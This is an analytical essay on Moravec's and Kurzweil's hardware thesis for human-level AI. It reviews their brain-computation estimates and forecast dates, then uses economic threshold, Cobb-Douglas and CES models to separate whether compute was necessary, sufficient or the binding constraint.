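# Was computing power necessary, sufficient or the binding constraint for human-level AI? The hardware thesis of Moravec and Kurzweil

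## The forecasts and the numbers behind them

The hardware thesis is the view that human-level artificial intelligence depends above all on computing power, so its arrival can be forecast from the falling price of computers. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, developed the argument in the 1970s while building a camera-guided mobile robot at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and continued it at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on speech recognition and wrote popular books about the future, made a similar argument part of a wider theory of accelerating technology. A certain amount of computing power might be necessary for human-level AI, that amount might be sufficient, or computing power might be the scarcest input in building it. The forecasts are consistent with all three readings.

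Both men worked in the same way. They estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs, worked out how many a fixed sum of money buys and how fast that number grows, and read off the year in which the two meet:

date = today + T × log₂(B / C)

Here B is the brain's processing rate, C is the rate that the chosen sum buys today, and T is the time in which C doubles. In *Rise of the Robots* (*Scientific American*, 1999), Moravec estimated that a typical personal computer was a million times too weak to match the brain. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, which is 20 years if C doubles every year and 40 if it doubles every two years. Moravec put the doubling time at one year then, but still allowed 30 or 40 years.

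The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the brain estimate, so an error of a factor of 100 in the estimate moves the date by fewer than seven doublings. For that reason, neither Moravec nor Kurzweil worried much about the exact figure.

### Two ways to measure a brain

Moravec started from a part of the nervous system that engineers could already imitate. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, as his measuring stick. About a million nerve fibres leave it, and each one signals an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image, roughly ten times a second. That makes ten million detections a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so a computer has to run 10^9 instructions per second to keep up with a retina. In Moravec's unit,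 the MIPS (million instructions per second), that is 1,000 MIPS. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, has about 100,000 times the retina's volume:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS = 10^14 instructions per second

In his 1999 article, Moravec redid the last step of the estimate by weight. He divided the brain's 1,500 grams by the 0.02 gram of image-processing circuitry in the retina to get a ratio of 75,000, then rounded the result to the same 100 million MIPS as before.

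Spread over 100 billion neurons, this comes to 1,000 instructions per neuron per second. Moravec granted that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. His estimate was for very efficient programs that reproduce the overall function of a group of a thousand neurons without copying how the group works.

Moravec also checked his brain estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue did the chess work of a 3-million-MIPS machine, one thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support because nobody had measured that fraction. Brain estimates of 10^13 or 10^15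 instructions per second would fit the match just as well if the fraction were a third or a three-hundredth, respectively.

Kurzweil counted parts. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, assumed that the brain does most of its calculating in the connections between neurons, and multiplied:

10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

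Kurzweil's estimate is 200 times Moravec's, and the whole difference comes from what each man chose to count. Kurzweil called his number conservatively high and added that an error of several orders of magnitude would shift his dates by only a few years. From 2000 onwards, his price curve is for neural-connection calculations, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones on suitable hardware. By his own estimate, that assumption shifts his dates by about six years.

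### Objections to the estimates

The weak step in Moravec's method is estimating the computing power of the rest of the brain from that of the retina. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec called this "a risky extrapolation" that had to serve until something better came along. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, criticised it in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* in March 1998. He wrote that the retina is highly optimised, rather uniform and has to be flat to work, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that could hold much more computing power than the retina in the same volume.

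Sandberg then made two other estimates. The first scaled by number of neurons. The brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons and the retina has 10^8, a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000, and he concluded that Moravec's 100 million MIPS might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But his ratio gives 1 to 10 million MIPS, which would make Moravec's figure too large. His second estimate does support a higher number. He assumed that the cortex contains about 10^8 columns, small groups of around 100 neurons, and that each column is linked to about 1 per cent of the others, which makes 10^14 links. At 100 spikes per second and one instruction per spike, he arrived at 10^10 MIPS, or 10^16 instructions per second. This is close to Kurzweil's result, as expected, because both men counted signals on connections.

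Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than neuron count. Two small neurons use as much tissue and energy as one neuron of twice the size, so evolution should have maximised useful computation per unit of volume. He accepted that the retina might be unusual but could not say in which direction. Because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin, evolution may have perfected it more than other tissue. In that case his brain figure was too high. But evolution had more freedom of design elsewhere in the brain, which could make the figure too low. He rejected counting switching events altogether, because the final computation matters, "not the fuss in doing it".

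This exchange did not settle the number, and later work has not narrowed the range much. Joseph Carlsmith examined the question in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, after consulting more than 30 experts. His four methods included modelling the brain's mechanisms, a refined form of Kurzweil's approach, and scaling up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, as Moravec did. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 floating-point operations (arithmetic on decimal numbers) per second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at below 10 per cent. Moravec's figure is a tenth of Carlsmith's 10^15 and Kurzweil's is 20 times as large, although the three units are only roughly comparable.

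### How the figures and dates moved

Moravec revised his estimate about once a decade. *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976) used a measure from information theory, the number of different states a system could move into next, expressed in bits per second. Moravec assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing once a millisecond, and got 40 × 10^12 bits per second. This was about a million times the maximum power of the PDP-10, the computer that most AI laboratories then used. A small machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10 cost about $1,000, and he expected the cost of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five. At that rate, a million dollars would buy human-equivalent computing power in about 1986.

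In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec switched to the retina method but scaled it by neuron count. *The Universal Robot* (1991) restated the result as ten trillion operations per second, the power of 10,000 Cray 2 supercomputers. In the 1998 paper and his book *Robot*, he scaled by volume instead, which raised the estimate to 10^14. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) reviews the whole series of estimates. Kurzweil's numbers changed much less between *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the 2001 essay and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

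| Forecast | Brain's processing rate | Machine | Date for the hardware | Moravec's recollection in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | 40 × 10^12 bits per second | $1 million | about 1986 | 10^12 operations per second, a few billion dollars, about ten years |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 operations per second | $10 million supercomputer; $1,000 personal computer | before 2010; by 2030 | 10^13, a $10,000 computer, about 2020 or 2030 |
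| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 instructions per second | $1,000 home computer | before 2030 | 10^14, a $1,000 computer, about 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 calculations per second | supercomputer; personal computer | 2010; about 2020 | – |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 calculations per second | supercomputer; $1,000 computer | 2010; about 2020 in the text, 2023 in a list of dates | – |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 calculations per second | supercomputer; personal computer | about 2010; about 2020 | – |

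Moravec's recollection does not quite match the record. He remembered a lower computing rate for the 1970s, in a different unit, and a price a thousand times higher. The prices are easier to reconcile than they look, because a million small machines at $1,000 each would have cost a billion dollars in 1976, and the million-dollar price applied only after ten years of falling costs. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, also recalled publishing a magazine article in 1978 that "implausibly" called for someone to invest billions in the hardware for one humanlike machine.

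In 1976 Moravec put human-level AI about ten years away, and in 1998 about thirty. His estimate of the brain's computing speed had grown, but most of the delay came from his assuming a much cheaper machine. In the 1970s he hoped for a crash programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings. By 1998 he thought that supercomputers would pass the brain's level within a decade but that nobody would use them for AI, since it made no sense to tie up a $20 million asset to produce one artificial human "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". AI would have to wait until computing power equal to the brain's cost about $1,000. His dates therefore depend on a guess about how much people would spend on AI, as well as on the trend in computer prices.

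Hardware dates are also easily mistaken for AI dates. In an imaginary dialogue in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), the Moravec of 1988 forecasts strong AI for about 2010, but *Mind Children* gave that date for a $10 million supercomputer with enough computing power. Moravec himself sometimes conflated the two. In the 1998 preface he projected "humanlike competence" in thousand-dollar computers in forty years, about a decade later than his date for the hardware.

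### Running a system and training it

The brain estimates are for running compute, the operations per second that a finished system needs. A system that learns from examples also requires training compute, the total number of operations used to produce it. Running compute is a rate and training compute is a total, so comparing them requires knowing how long training lasts.

Moravec wrote in 1998 that a robot's learning, unlike an animal's, can be copied. He imagined large computers at the factory, with perhaps 1,000 times the power that fits into a robot, working through the training data and passing the results to thousands of modest machines. He gave no figure for the total computation, but if a robot needs 10^14 instructions per second, a factory computer would run at 10^17 and execute about 8 × 10^23 instructions in three months of training. Kurzweil described the same advantage in his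 own work. His team spent years teaching one research computer to recognise speech, after which anyone could download the trained patterns in seconds.

Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil built this into his dates, so the price of a computer that could run a human-level system is a poor guide to who could afford to make one. Carlsmith noted in a shorter summary for Open Philanthropy that the hardware needed to train a system is related to the hardware needed to run it. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used brain estimates as one input to forecast when it would become feasible to train various kinds of AI system, which is not how Moravec and Kurzweil used them.

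Software here means everything besides hardware that makes a system intelligent: its algorithms, its architecture (how its parts fit together) and its learned content. Training, which uses compute, is one way to produce that content. Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that hardware would be useless without software, but they had different expectations about how people would get it.

### What counted as human-level

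Moravec's standard for human-level AI included a body. In the 1999 article he predicted that by 2040 the field would achieve "a freely moving machine with the intellectual capabilities of a human being". In the 1998 paper he compared human skills to a landscape that rising computer performance slowly floods, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. Once the water covered the peaks, he predicted, machines would be able to converse as intelligently as any human on any subject. His 1991 test was more economic and required robots that could replace people in every essential task.

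In 2001 Kurzweil defined human levels of intelligence just as broadly, as covering all the ways in which people are intelligent, including musical and artistic aptitude, creativity, moving physically through the world, and understanding and responding properly to emotion.

In late 2026 people still disagree on whether any system meets such a standard, partly because these abilities have not advanced together. Someone who judges by mathematics or programming may say that the best systems already do. By either man's wording, a system that works only through text and a screen falls short however well it reasons, because it cannot cook a meal or find its way across a building site. The phrase also leaves open whether a machine has to equal an average adult or the best specialist in each field, and whether superhuman skill in one area makes up for weakness in another.

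People also differ on what counts as evidence of a mind. Deep Blue's builders saw it as a database of openings and endings, some tuned scoring functions and a great deal of speed, while Kasparov, who played against it, thought he had met an "alien intelligence". Moravec sided with Kasparov. He held that the evidence for a mind lies in what a machine does, and he expected the engineers who knew advanced robots best to be the last to admit that the robots had minds. He also noticed how quickly people revise their standards. People called early computers that could do the arithmetic of thousands of mathematicians "giant brains", but a few decades later hardly anyone thought of arithmetic as a sign of intelligence.

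## Three claims about compute: necessary, sufficient, binding

The claims that compute was necessary or sufficient are about a stated amount of it, such as Moravec's 10^14 instructions per second. The claim that compute was the binding constraint is about what more of it would have done for AI at a stated time. Each claim has several versions, and evidence against one version often doesn't count against another.

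### Necessity

The necessity claim is that nobody could have built human-level AI with less than some amount of compute. The strict version covers every possible program, including those no person would ever think of. The weaker version covers only the programs that people could realistically have found with the knowledge, time and staff they had.

The two minimums can be far apart, since people may only be able to write a very efficient program after years of studying an inefficient one. Algorithmic progress lowers the minimum for findable programs but not the strict minimum, so the weaker version needs a date.

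The brain's compute is only an upper limit on the minimum needed for human-level intelligence, because the brain is one design that works and a better one might need much less.

Whether a given amount of computing power is necessary to run a human-level AI also depends on how fast the AI has to think. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought it probably foolish to expect human-level AI before hardware matched the brain, but he allowed one "far-fetched" exception, in which weaker hardware might be enough if the builders accepted a very slow mind. Suppose a program needs 10^14 instructions per second to keep up with a person. A computer a thousand times slower, with enough memory, could run the same program but would take nearly three years to do one day's thinking. That delay would make the program useless for controlling a robot, though it might be tolerable for doing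 mathematics.

For training compute, the same question is whether training can finish in time. A single machine running at Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing speed would need about 250 years to do the training that he imagined a factory computer doing in three months.

### Sufficiency

The sufficiency claim is that human-level AI would follow once a stated amount of compute was available. The strongest version is that it would follow immediately, which is plausible only if the software already exists or is trivial to write.

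A more common version allows software to lag behind hardware. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, attributed to several writers, including Moravec, the argument that cheap hardware would exceed the brain within several decades, that the software would probably follow within two more, and that human-level AI would therefore exist before 2060. In a related blog post, *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) gave the lag as 30 years instead of 20. Cheap compute might attract more researchers and let each of them try more ideas, but that does not determine how long they will take. Sandberg thought that software might depend on rare insights and on experiments that people must do in sequence, in which case 10,000 researchers working for one year could not match 1,000 working for ten. If so, the lag could be almost any length. Bostrom (1998),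 in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, avoided the problem by treating the date of the hardware and the creation of the software as separate questions.

In the third version, a computer does the programmers' work by generating candidate programs, testing them and keeping the best, roughly as evolution did with animals. This version needs far more compute, because the computer has to run every candidate for the full length of its test. Testing a million candidates for one simulated year each, at 10^14 instructions per second, takes about 3 × 10^27 instructions, or a million years on one brain-scale machine. A million candidates is an arbitrary figure, and nobody knows the right number. The search also needs a test that measures progress towards general intelligence, which somebody has to design. Training a neural network is a restricted kind of automated search, in which people choose the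 architecture and the computer adjusts the network's internal numbers.

### The binding constraint

Compute was the binding constraint at a given time if more of it would have advanced AI more than a comparable increase in any other input. This claim does not involve a fixed amount of compute. Moravec's phrase "pacing factor" suggests a claim of this kind.

Economists have a precise version of the idea of a binding constraint. In *Growth Diagnostics* (2005), Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco set out to help governments of poor countries choose which reforms to make first. For each distortion in an economy, such as a tax or a failure of the credit market, they defined a number λ, the direct gain in welfare from reducing that distortion slightly. This number is also known as a shadow price, the value of relaxing a limit by one unit. Where there is no distortion, the constraint does not bind and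 λ is zero. They advised starting with the distortion that had the largest λ.

Hausmann and colleagues warned against simply attacking the biggest distortion in an economy. A country may tax foreign borrowing very heavily, but removing the tax could do almost nothing for growth if firms have few projects worth borrowing for. Likewise, the millionfold shortfall in computing power that Moravec saw in personal computers does not by itself show that faster ones would have brought human-level AI any closer.

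Anyone who claims that compute was the binding constraint also has to specify the other constraints it is being compared with. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, argued that one cannot judge whether education holds back a country's growth without looking at everything else that firms there need. In AI, the other constraints might be researchers, ideas, data or money, and compute can be more limiting than one of them but not than another.

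Which constraint is found to be binding can depend on which candidates are compared. For example, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asked whether AI that does AI research could speed up its own progress without extra hardware or staff. He concluded that the binding constraint was probably efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on tasks AI can already do, rather than capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. He held the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed, so his result does not show which of those two was scarcer. He also distinguished between compute used to train a system, to run it, and to test ideas in experiments. A laboratory could have plenty of compute for one of these uses and too little for another.

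### A threshold example

Suppose human-level AI needs at least 100 units of compute and at least 100 units of software. Compute starts at 1 unit and doubles every year, so it reaches 100 after log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 years. Software doubles every six years. The table gives the waiting time in years for two starting points.

| | Software starts at 25 | Software starts at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute reaches 100 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
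| Software reaches 100 | 12 | 1.9 |
| Human-level AI | 12 | 6.6 |
| Human-level AI if compute starts twice as high | 12 | 5.6 |
| Human-level AI if software starts twice as high | 6.6 | 6.6 |

In both columns, 100 units of compute are necessary and the price trend is the same. When software starts at 25, extra compute saves no time, so its shadow price is zero, while doubling the software saves more than five years. When software starts at 80, doubling compute saves a year and better software saves no time. The binding constraint changes at a starting level of about 46 units of software, where both inputs reach the required level at the same time. A forecaster who follows only the price of computers gets the date right when software starts at 80 but is more than five years early when it starts at 25, and can't tell from the hardware data which case applies.

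The example assumes that software improves at a rate that doesn't depend on compute. In practice, researchers use compute to test their ideas, so more compute could also speed up software progress. If it shortened the doubling time of software from six years to five, software that started at 25 would be ready after ten years instead of twelve. Much of the disagreement about whether compute was the bottleneck is about the size of this indirect effect.

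The threshold also treats everything below 100 as worthless. Suppose instead that a system's performance equals the smaller of its compute and its software. With software starting at 25, compute limits performance for the first 5.6 years, and software limits it after that. More compute in the second year would have produced better AI that year without changing the date of human-level AI. So compute can be the binding constraint on current progress without affecting when the goal is reached.

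### When one input can replace another

Real systems can often trade compute against better methods. A production function, the economist's formula for how much output a mix of inputs yields, can represent this. The simplest one with trade-offs is the Cobb–Douglas function:

P = C^a × S^(1 − a)

Here P is performance, C is compute, S is software, and a is the weight of compute, a number between 0 and 1. If a is one half, P is the square root of C × S, so a performance of 100 requires C × S to be 10,000. This could be 100 units of each, 10 units of compute with 1,000 of software, or 1 unit of compute with 10,000 of software, so no particular amount of compute is necessary.

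With the growth rates from the threshold example, if software starts at 25, human-level AI arrives after 7.4 years and uses 170 units of compute. If software starts at 80, it arrives after 6.0 years and uses 63. In either case, doubling compute today brings the date forward by about ten months, so compute can still be the binding constraint.

Doubling software also saves about ten months, so whether compute binds depends on what "comparable" means in the definition. At the start, with 1 unit of compute and 25 of software, a small addition to compute raises performance 25 times as much as an equal addition to software, because there is so little compute. The same percentage increase in either input, however, raises performance equally. Neither comparison shows what an extra dollar buys, which is what someone with a budget needs to know. For that person, with equal weights, compute binds if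 doubling it costs less than doubling software.

A laboratory that can freely buy both inputs will shift spending towards whichever adds more per dollar until both add the same amount. At that point neither input binds in the dollar sense. The claim that an input was binding is most informative when people could not buy more of it at any reasonable price, perhaps because the chips did not exist or only a few people had the right skills.

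The Cobb–Douglas function assumes a particular degree of flexibility. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function lets it vary:

P = [a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × S^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is about the percentage by which a cost-conscious buyer raises the ratio of compute to the other input when the relative price of compute falls by 1 per cent. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. The formula approaches Cobb–Douglas as σ approaches 1, and the threshold example as σ approaches 0.

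The next table gives the requirements for a performance of 100 with equal weights.

| σ | ρ | Least compute, with unlimited software | Compute that is enough with no software at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | very large and negative | 100 | no amount |
| 0.5 | −1 | 50 | no amount |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 18 | no amount |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 3 | no amount |
| 1 | 0 | any amount above zero | no amount |
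| 2 | 0.5 | none | 400 |

Compute is necessary only when compute and software are complements, and even then the amount needed falls quickly as σ approaches 1. Compute is sufficient regardless of software only if σ is above 1. It can be the binding constraint anywhere in the table, but it binds most severely where compute is scarce and the two inputs are hard to substitute for each other. With 25 times as much software as compute, a small unit of compute is worth 625 units of software if σ is 0.5, 25 if it is 1, and 5 if it is 2.

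Economists usually apply these formulas to an earlier step, the research that produces better software, where the inputs are compute for experiments and the work of human or artificial researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025) used the CES function this way in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, and their two estimates of σ for AI laboratories, 2.58 and −0.10, fall on opposite sides of 1.

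Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips and an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers. Software progress there reaches at most 32 times today's pace if ρ is −0.2 and 4 times if it is −0.5, but has no ceiling under Cobb–Douglas. Tadepalli's model instead gives a limit on the gains from unlimited compute. If AI can do half of all research tasks and people must do the rest, unlimited compute raises research output at most about sixfold at his value of σ, 0.61. With 90 per cent of tasks automated, the limit is more than 350-fold. The gain from extra compute therefore depends on what the software can already do.

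A serious weakness of all these numbers is that economists mostly estimate σ from situations in which the ratio of inputs changes by about a factor of two, while AI forecasts extend the formula over many factors of ten. Forethought also cited a suggestion by the economist Chad Jones that σ is low in the short run and close to 1 in the long run, because people eventually invent new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. If that is true of AI, a team with one year to finish might need an amount of compute that a field with thirty years could do without.

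### Eight combinations

In general, knowing whether one of the three claims is true doesn't establish whether the others are. The cases below illustrate this, with 100 units of compute as the stated amount, a lag of ten years, and today as the date of the binding-constraint claim. Computers now have 1 unit of compute, and that amount doubles every year. The rival input is work on software. Except in the seventh case, doubling it costs the same as doubling compute.

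| Necessary | Sufficient | Binding | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | A finished program needs 100 units, and no cheaper program is possible. |
| yes | yes | no | Every program needs 100 units. Programmers then need ten years with such machines to finish one, and twice as many would need five. Doubling compute saves one year. |
| yes | no | yes | Every program needs 100 units, and slow machines limit what systems can do today. When compute reaches 100, the software will still be thirty years away. |
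| yes | no | no | Every program needs 100 units, but existing programs gain nothing from faster machines, and the missing idea is fifty years away. |
| no | yes | yes | A wasteful finished program needs 100 units. A clever one could run on 10, but it would take twenty years to write. |
| no | yes | no | The wasteful program exists, but a team is two years from finishing a clever one that runs on 1 unit. Doubling the team would save a year. |
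| no | no | yes | Compute and software trade off as in the Cobb–Douglas formula. The software is so poor that 100 units will not be enough within ten years, but compute is much cheaper to double. |
| no | no | no | The missing idea will run on an ordinary laptop, and faster machines will not help anyone find it. |

The one exception is when 100 units are both strictly necessary and immediately sufficient. AI then arrives exactly when compute reaches 100 units, so only compute can change the date, and compute must be the binding constraint until then. If there can be a lag between reaching 100 units and achieving AI, compute need not be the binding constraint.

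People often defend the hardware thesis in a way that resembles the case with a wasteful program and a slow, clever alternative. In that case compute determines the date, but that much of it is not necessary, since patient researchers could have managed with a tenth as much.

### How to test the claims

| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary for any possible program | A mathematical proof that no program can manage with less | One human-level system that uses less, however its makers found it |
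| Necessary for any program that people could have found | Many well-staffed attempts fail with less compute, and similar methods work with more | People build a human-level system with less, without help from larger systems |
| Sufficient at once | Human-level AI appears as soon as the compute does | The compute is available and human-level AI does not appear |
| Sufficient after a lag | Human-level AI appears within the lag, through work that needed the cheaper compute | The lag runs out |
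| Sufficient through automated search | A search of the stated size succeeds with little human design | A fair trial of that size fails |
| Binding at a given date, against a named rival | More compute with unchanged methods improves AI more than equally expensive work on the rival | More compute adds little or nothing, or equal spending on the rival adds more |

The claim that a certain amount of compute is necessary covers every possible program, so one program that works with less would refute it. Failed attempts can't prove it, because people may have missed a better program. Proving the strict version would take a mathematical lower bound on the compute that any program needs. Computer scientists can prove such bounds for some exactly defined problems, such as the minimum number of comparisons needed in the worst case to sort a list by comparing pairs of items, but nobody has defined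 human-level intelligence that exactly.

Whether something is a counterexample depends on the version of the claim. Suppose a laboratory trains a large system and uses its answers to teach a small one, which ends up just as capable on a tenth of the running compute. The small system refutes the claim that every possible program needs as much running compute as the large one, but not the claim about programs that people could have found, because its makers needed the large system to build it.

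If the claim that compute is sufficient states a lag and is false, it is easy to refute once the lag has passed, provided that people agree on whether human-level AI has arrived. Without a stated lag, nothing could refute it. Even a successful forecast only weakly supports the claim. In the threshold example with software starting at 80, AI arrives on the day compute reaches 100, so a forecast that compute would be sufficient with no lag would succeed, but only because the software had been ready for nearly five years.

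The binding-constraint claim is the hardest to test, because it compares what happened with what would have happened given more compute or, alternatively, better methods. Development economists face the same difficulty. *Growth Diagnostics for a Resource-Rich Transition Economy*, a study of Mongolia, relied on indirect signs because there was too little data to estimate shadow prices. Harvard's Growth Lab looks for inputs that are scarce and therefore expensive. Compute could have been the bottleneck even though it got cheaper for decades, because its shadow price would have stayed high as long as researchers stood to gain a lot from having more. Better evidence is what people did with extra compute when they got it, and whether new methods achieved comparable gains on old machines.

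Money is an especially hard alternative to rule out, since it can buy both compute and researchers. Drawing on more than a decade of practice, Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues reported in *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth* that it is often hard to disprove that finance is the main limit on a country's growth. Anyone who claims that compute held AI back has to consider whether the real shortage was of people willing to pay for it.

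### Two neighbouring ideas

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), the best-known argument for the importance of compute, is often mistaken for the hardware thesis. Sutton argued that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use ever more computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge of a particular problem, as in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The general methods were search, in which a program explores many possibilities, and learning. He wrote that building in human knowledge always helps in the short term but eventually holds a field back.

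Sutton's lesson is advice to researchers about which methods to pursue. He gave no amount of compute that human-level AI requires and no date by which it should arrive. He took the growth of compute for granted and asked how best to use it. His lesson could be right even if all three claims about compute were false. General methods might win every time even if human-level AI could run on a laptop and lacked only one idea. If computers had stopped improving in 1990, his advice would have lost its main premise, but any amount of compute necessary for human-level AI would not have changed. His account of speech recognition also leaves room for software as the bottleneck, since success came when computation was plentiful and "a means was found to put it to good use".

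Hardware overhang, the other neighbouring idea, can result from slow progress in software. *AI Impacts' Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. The threshold example with software starting at 25 ends in an overhang. When the software is ready after 12 years, compute has reached 4,096 units, enough to run 40 systems at once. Such an overhang means that compute was not immediately sufficient, because the software was still missing, and that compute was not the binding constraint at the end.

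Sandberg concluded that the speed of change after the first human-level system depends on whether hardware or software comes last. If hardware comes last, the first system will use nearly all the compute its makers can afford, so there will be few copies and further progress will be gradual. If software comes last, there will be many copies immediately and change could be very sudden.

That argument assumes that making a system takes about as much hardware as running it, which is wrong for systems that learn. Moravec's factory computer could run a thousand copies of the result on the day it finished training, even if a lack of training compute had held up the project until then. So being able to run many copies is poor evidence that compute had stopped being the binding constraint.

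People also use "compute overhang" in other ways. *LessWrong's Computing Overhang* applies it to new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently. *Taboo “compute overhang”* suggests that the best candidate for a standard definition is that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. By the second definition, a laboratory with plenty of money and access to spare chips would have an overhang even if its next system fell far short of human level.

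## What Moravec claimed

Moravec made all three claims about compute between 1976 and 2000, but he never set them out separately and tended to retreat to narrower versions when questioned. He most consistently claimed that compute was the binding constraint on AI in his own time.

Moravec's views grew out of a disagreement with John McCarthy, who founded the Stanford laboratory where Moravec was a graduate student. McCarthy worked on programs that reason, which had already beaten people in a few narrow areas, and he thought existing computers lacked only the right software to be fully intelligent. As Moravec remembered it in 2004, McCarthy joked that the missing theory would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec worked on vision. The laboratory's PDP-10 could not do even simple stereo vision in real time, and he concluded that it was much further from doing the work of a whole nervous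 system.

### The missing ingredient, 1976 to 1978

Moravec argued at the start of his 1976 essay that many ideas of the time for achieving artificial intelligence left out an "essential ingredient", processing power. He wrote that the millionfold gap in processing power between the PDP-10 computer and the brain had distorted the field's work and was "a reason" for the field's disappointing progress.

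His main argument was an analogy between computing power in AI and engine power in flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before people managed it. Without enough power for its weight, an aircraft is "heartbreakingly difficult" to build, as Samuel Langley found with his steam-powered machines. With enough power, Moravec wrote, "anything will fly", even a roof shingle. Engineers learned most about lift and turbulence after they had some experience with poor aeroplanes, and within a few decades their aircraft far surpassed birds.

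Taken literally, that sentence implies that power is sufficient, because it can make up for any weakness in design. The rest of the analogy is more modest. Moravec wrote that flight without much power is very hard, not that it is impossible, and one of his examples was the attempts at human-powered flight then under way. In August 1977 the Gossamer Condor, a very light aircraft, flew a figure-of-eight course powered only by its pilot's pedalling. Good design had made up for the lack of engine power, but more than seventy years after the first powered aeroplanes. If AI is similar, compute determines how soon people succeed, and a patient team might eventually manage with much less.

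Moravec also asserted that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and that the machines of the time were too slow to run them. If so, the software for those problems existed, and enough computing power would have solved them immediately. He gave no examples in that passage and did not say whether "most" included general intelligence. The claim is easy to understand for chess, where a program could in principle examine every line of play, but it is much harder to say what the brute-force program for understanding a story would be.

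Moravec's next step does not assume that the programs already exist. He argued that more compute would let researchers compare rival methods by experiment, and would let compute-intensive compilers turn easily written programs into fast ones. The first results would be inefficient, but they would help to improve themselves. In the end, he wrote, people would have systems as efficient and clever as any that theorists could design, "but sooner", because machines would have done more of the work. This is the indirect effect of compute on software progress. Since Moravec concedes that the theorists would get there eventually, his argument here is that more compute would speed up progress, not that it is necessary.

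Moravec thought that, in the meantime, the shortage of computing power was misdirecting research. Researchers looked for methods that needed little computing, even where nothing suggested that such methods existed. He called this honourable science but a slow way to achieve AI. He thought they avoided the subject of compute because they saw no remedy and feared that AI would look impractical and lose its funding. He also accused the field's leaders of snobbery for wanting to model AI on theoretical physics, discovering laws of intelligence before building machines. Moravec expected incremental engineering and "occasional insights into sub-problems" to solve AI's problems. He asked where space travel would be if Robert Goddard and Wernher von Braun had looked for universal laws of rocket construction before building any rockets.

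His best evidence came from his own robot. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) describes a program that steered a vehicle around obstacles using a television camera. The program took several minutes to process each picture, and he often had to wait hours, for tens of pictures, to tell whether a change had helped. Many promising ideas would have made the program another 10 or 100 times slower, so testing them would have taken days or weeks. Some of these, such as taking pictures more often than every two feet, needed hardly any extra programming and were "almost certain to improve things".

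That example directly supports the binding-constraint claim, since Moravec knew what he would do with more compute and had good reason to expect better results from nearly the same methods. But it covers only one vision project, and he did not compare faster machines with other uses of the money, such as hiring a second programmer. He also limited the claim in the 1978 article, where he called slow machines "a major reason" for AI's difficulties. He applied the shortfall, which he now put at 100,000 to a million times, to functions for which people are specially wired, such as sight. Part of the shortage was due to budgets. The largest scientific computers ran about 100 times as fast as a PDP-10 but cost about $10 million, compared with half a million dollars for a new PDP-10.

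Moravec's claim that computing power was necessary was weaker in these years than the millionfold gap suggests, because he thought that most of the gap came from using general-purpose computers. He calculated in 1976 that a PDP-10's processor, with perhaps 100,000 switching devices, could reach 10^12 bits per second, a fortieth of his figure for the brain, if someone rewired it for each new task. In 1978 he added that the parts of a single PDP-10, suitably rearranged, might do the work of the human visual system. The drawback was that more efficient programs and circuits take longer to design. A program in Lisp, the usual language of AI research, might need 10 to 100 times as much computing as one in machine code but was much easier to write. His brain-scale figure was therefore the computing power that people would need if they built AI in a convenient way, with programs they could realistically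 have found.

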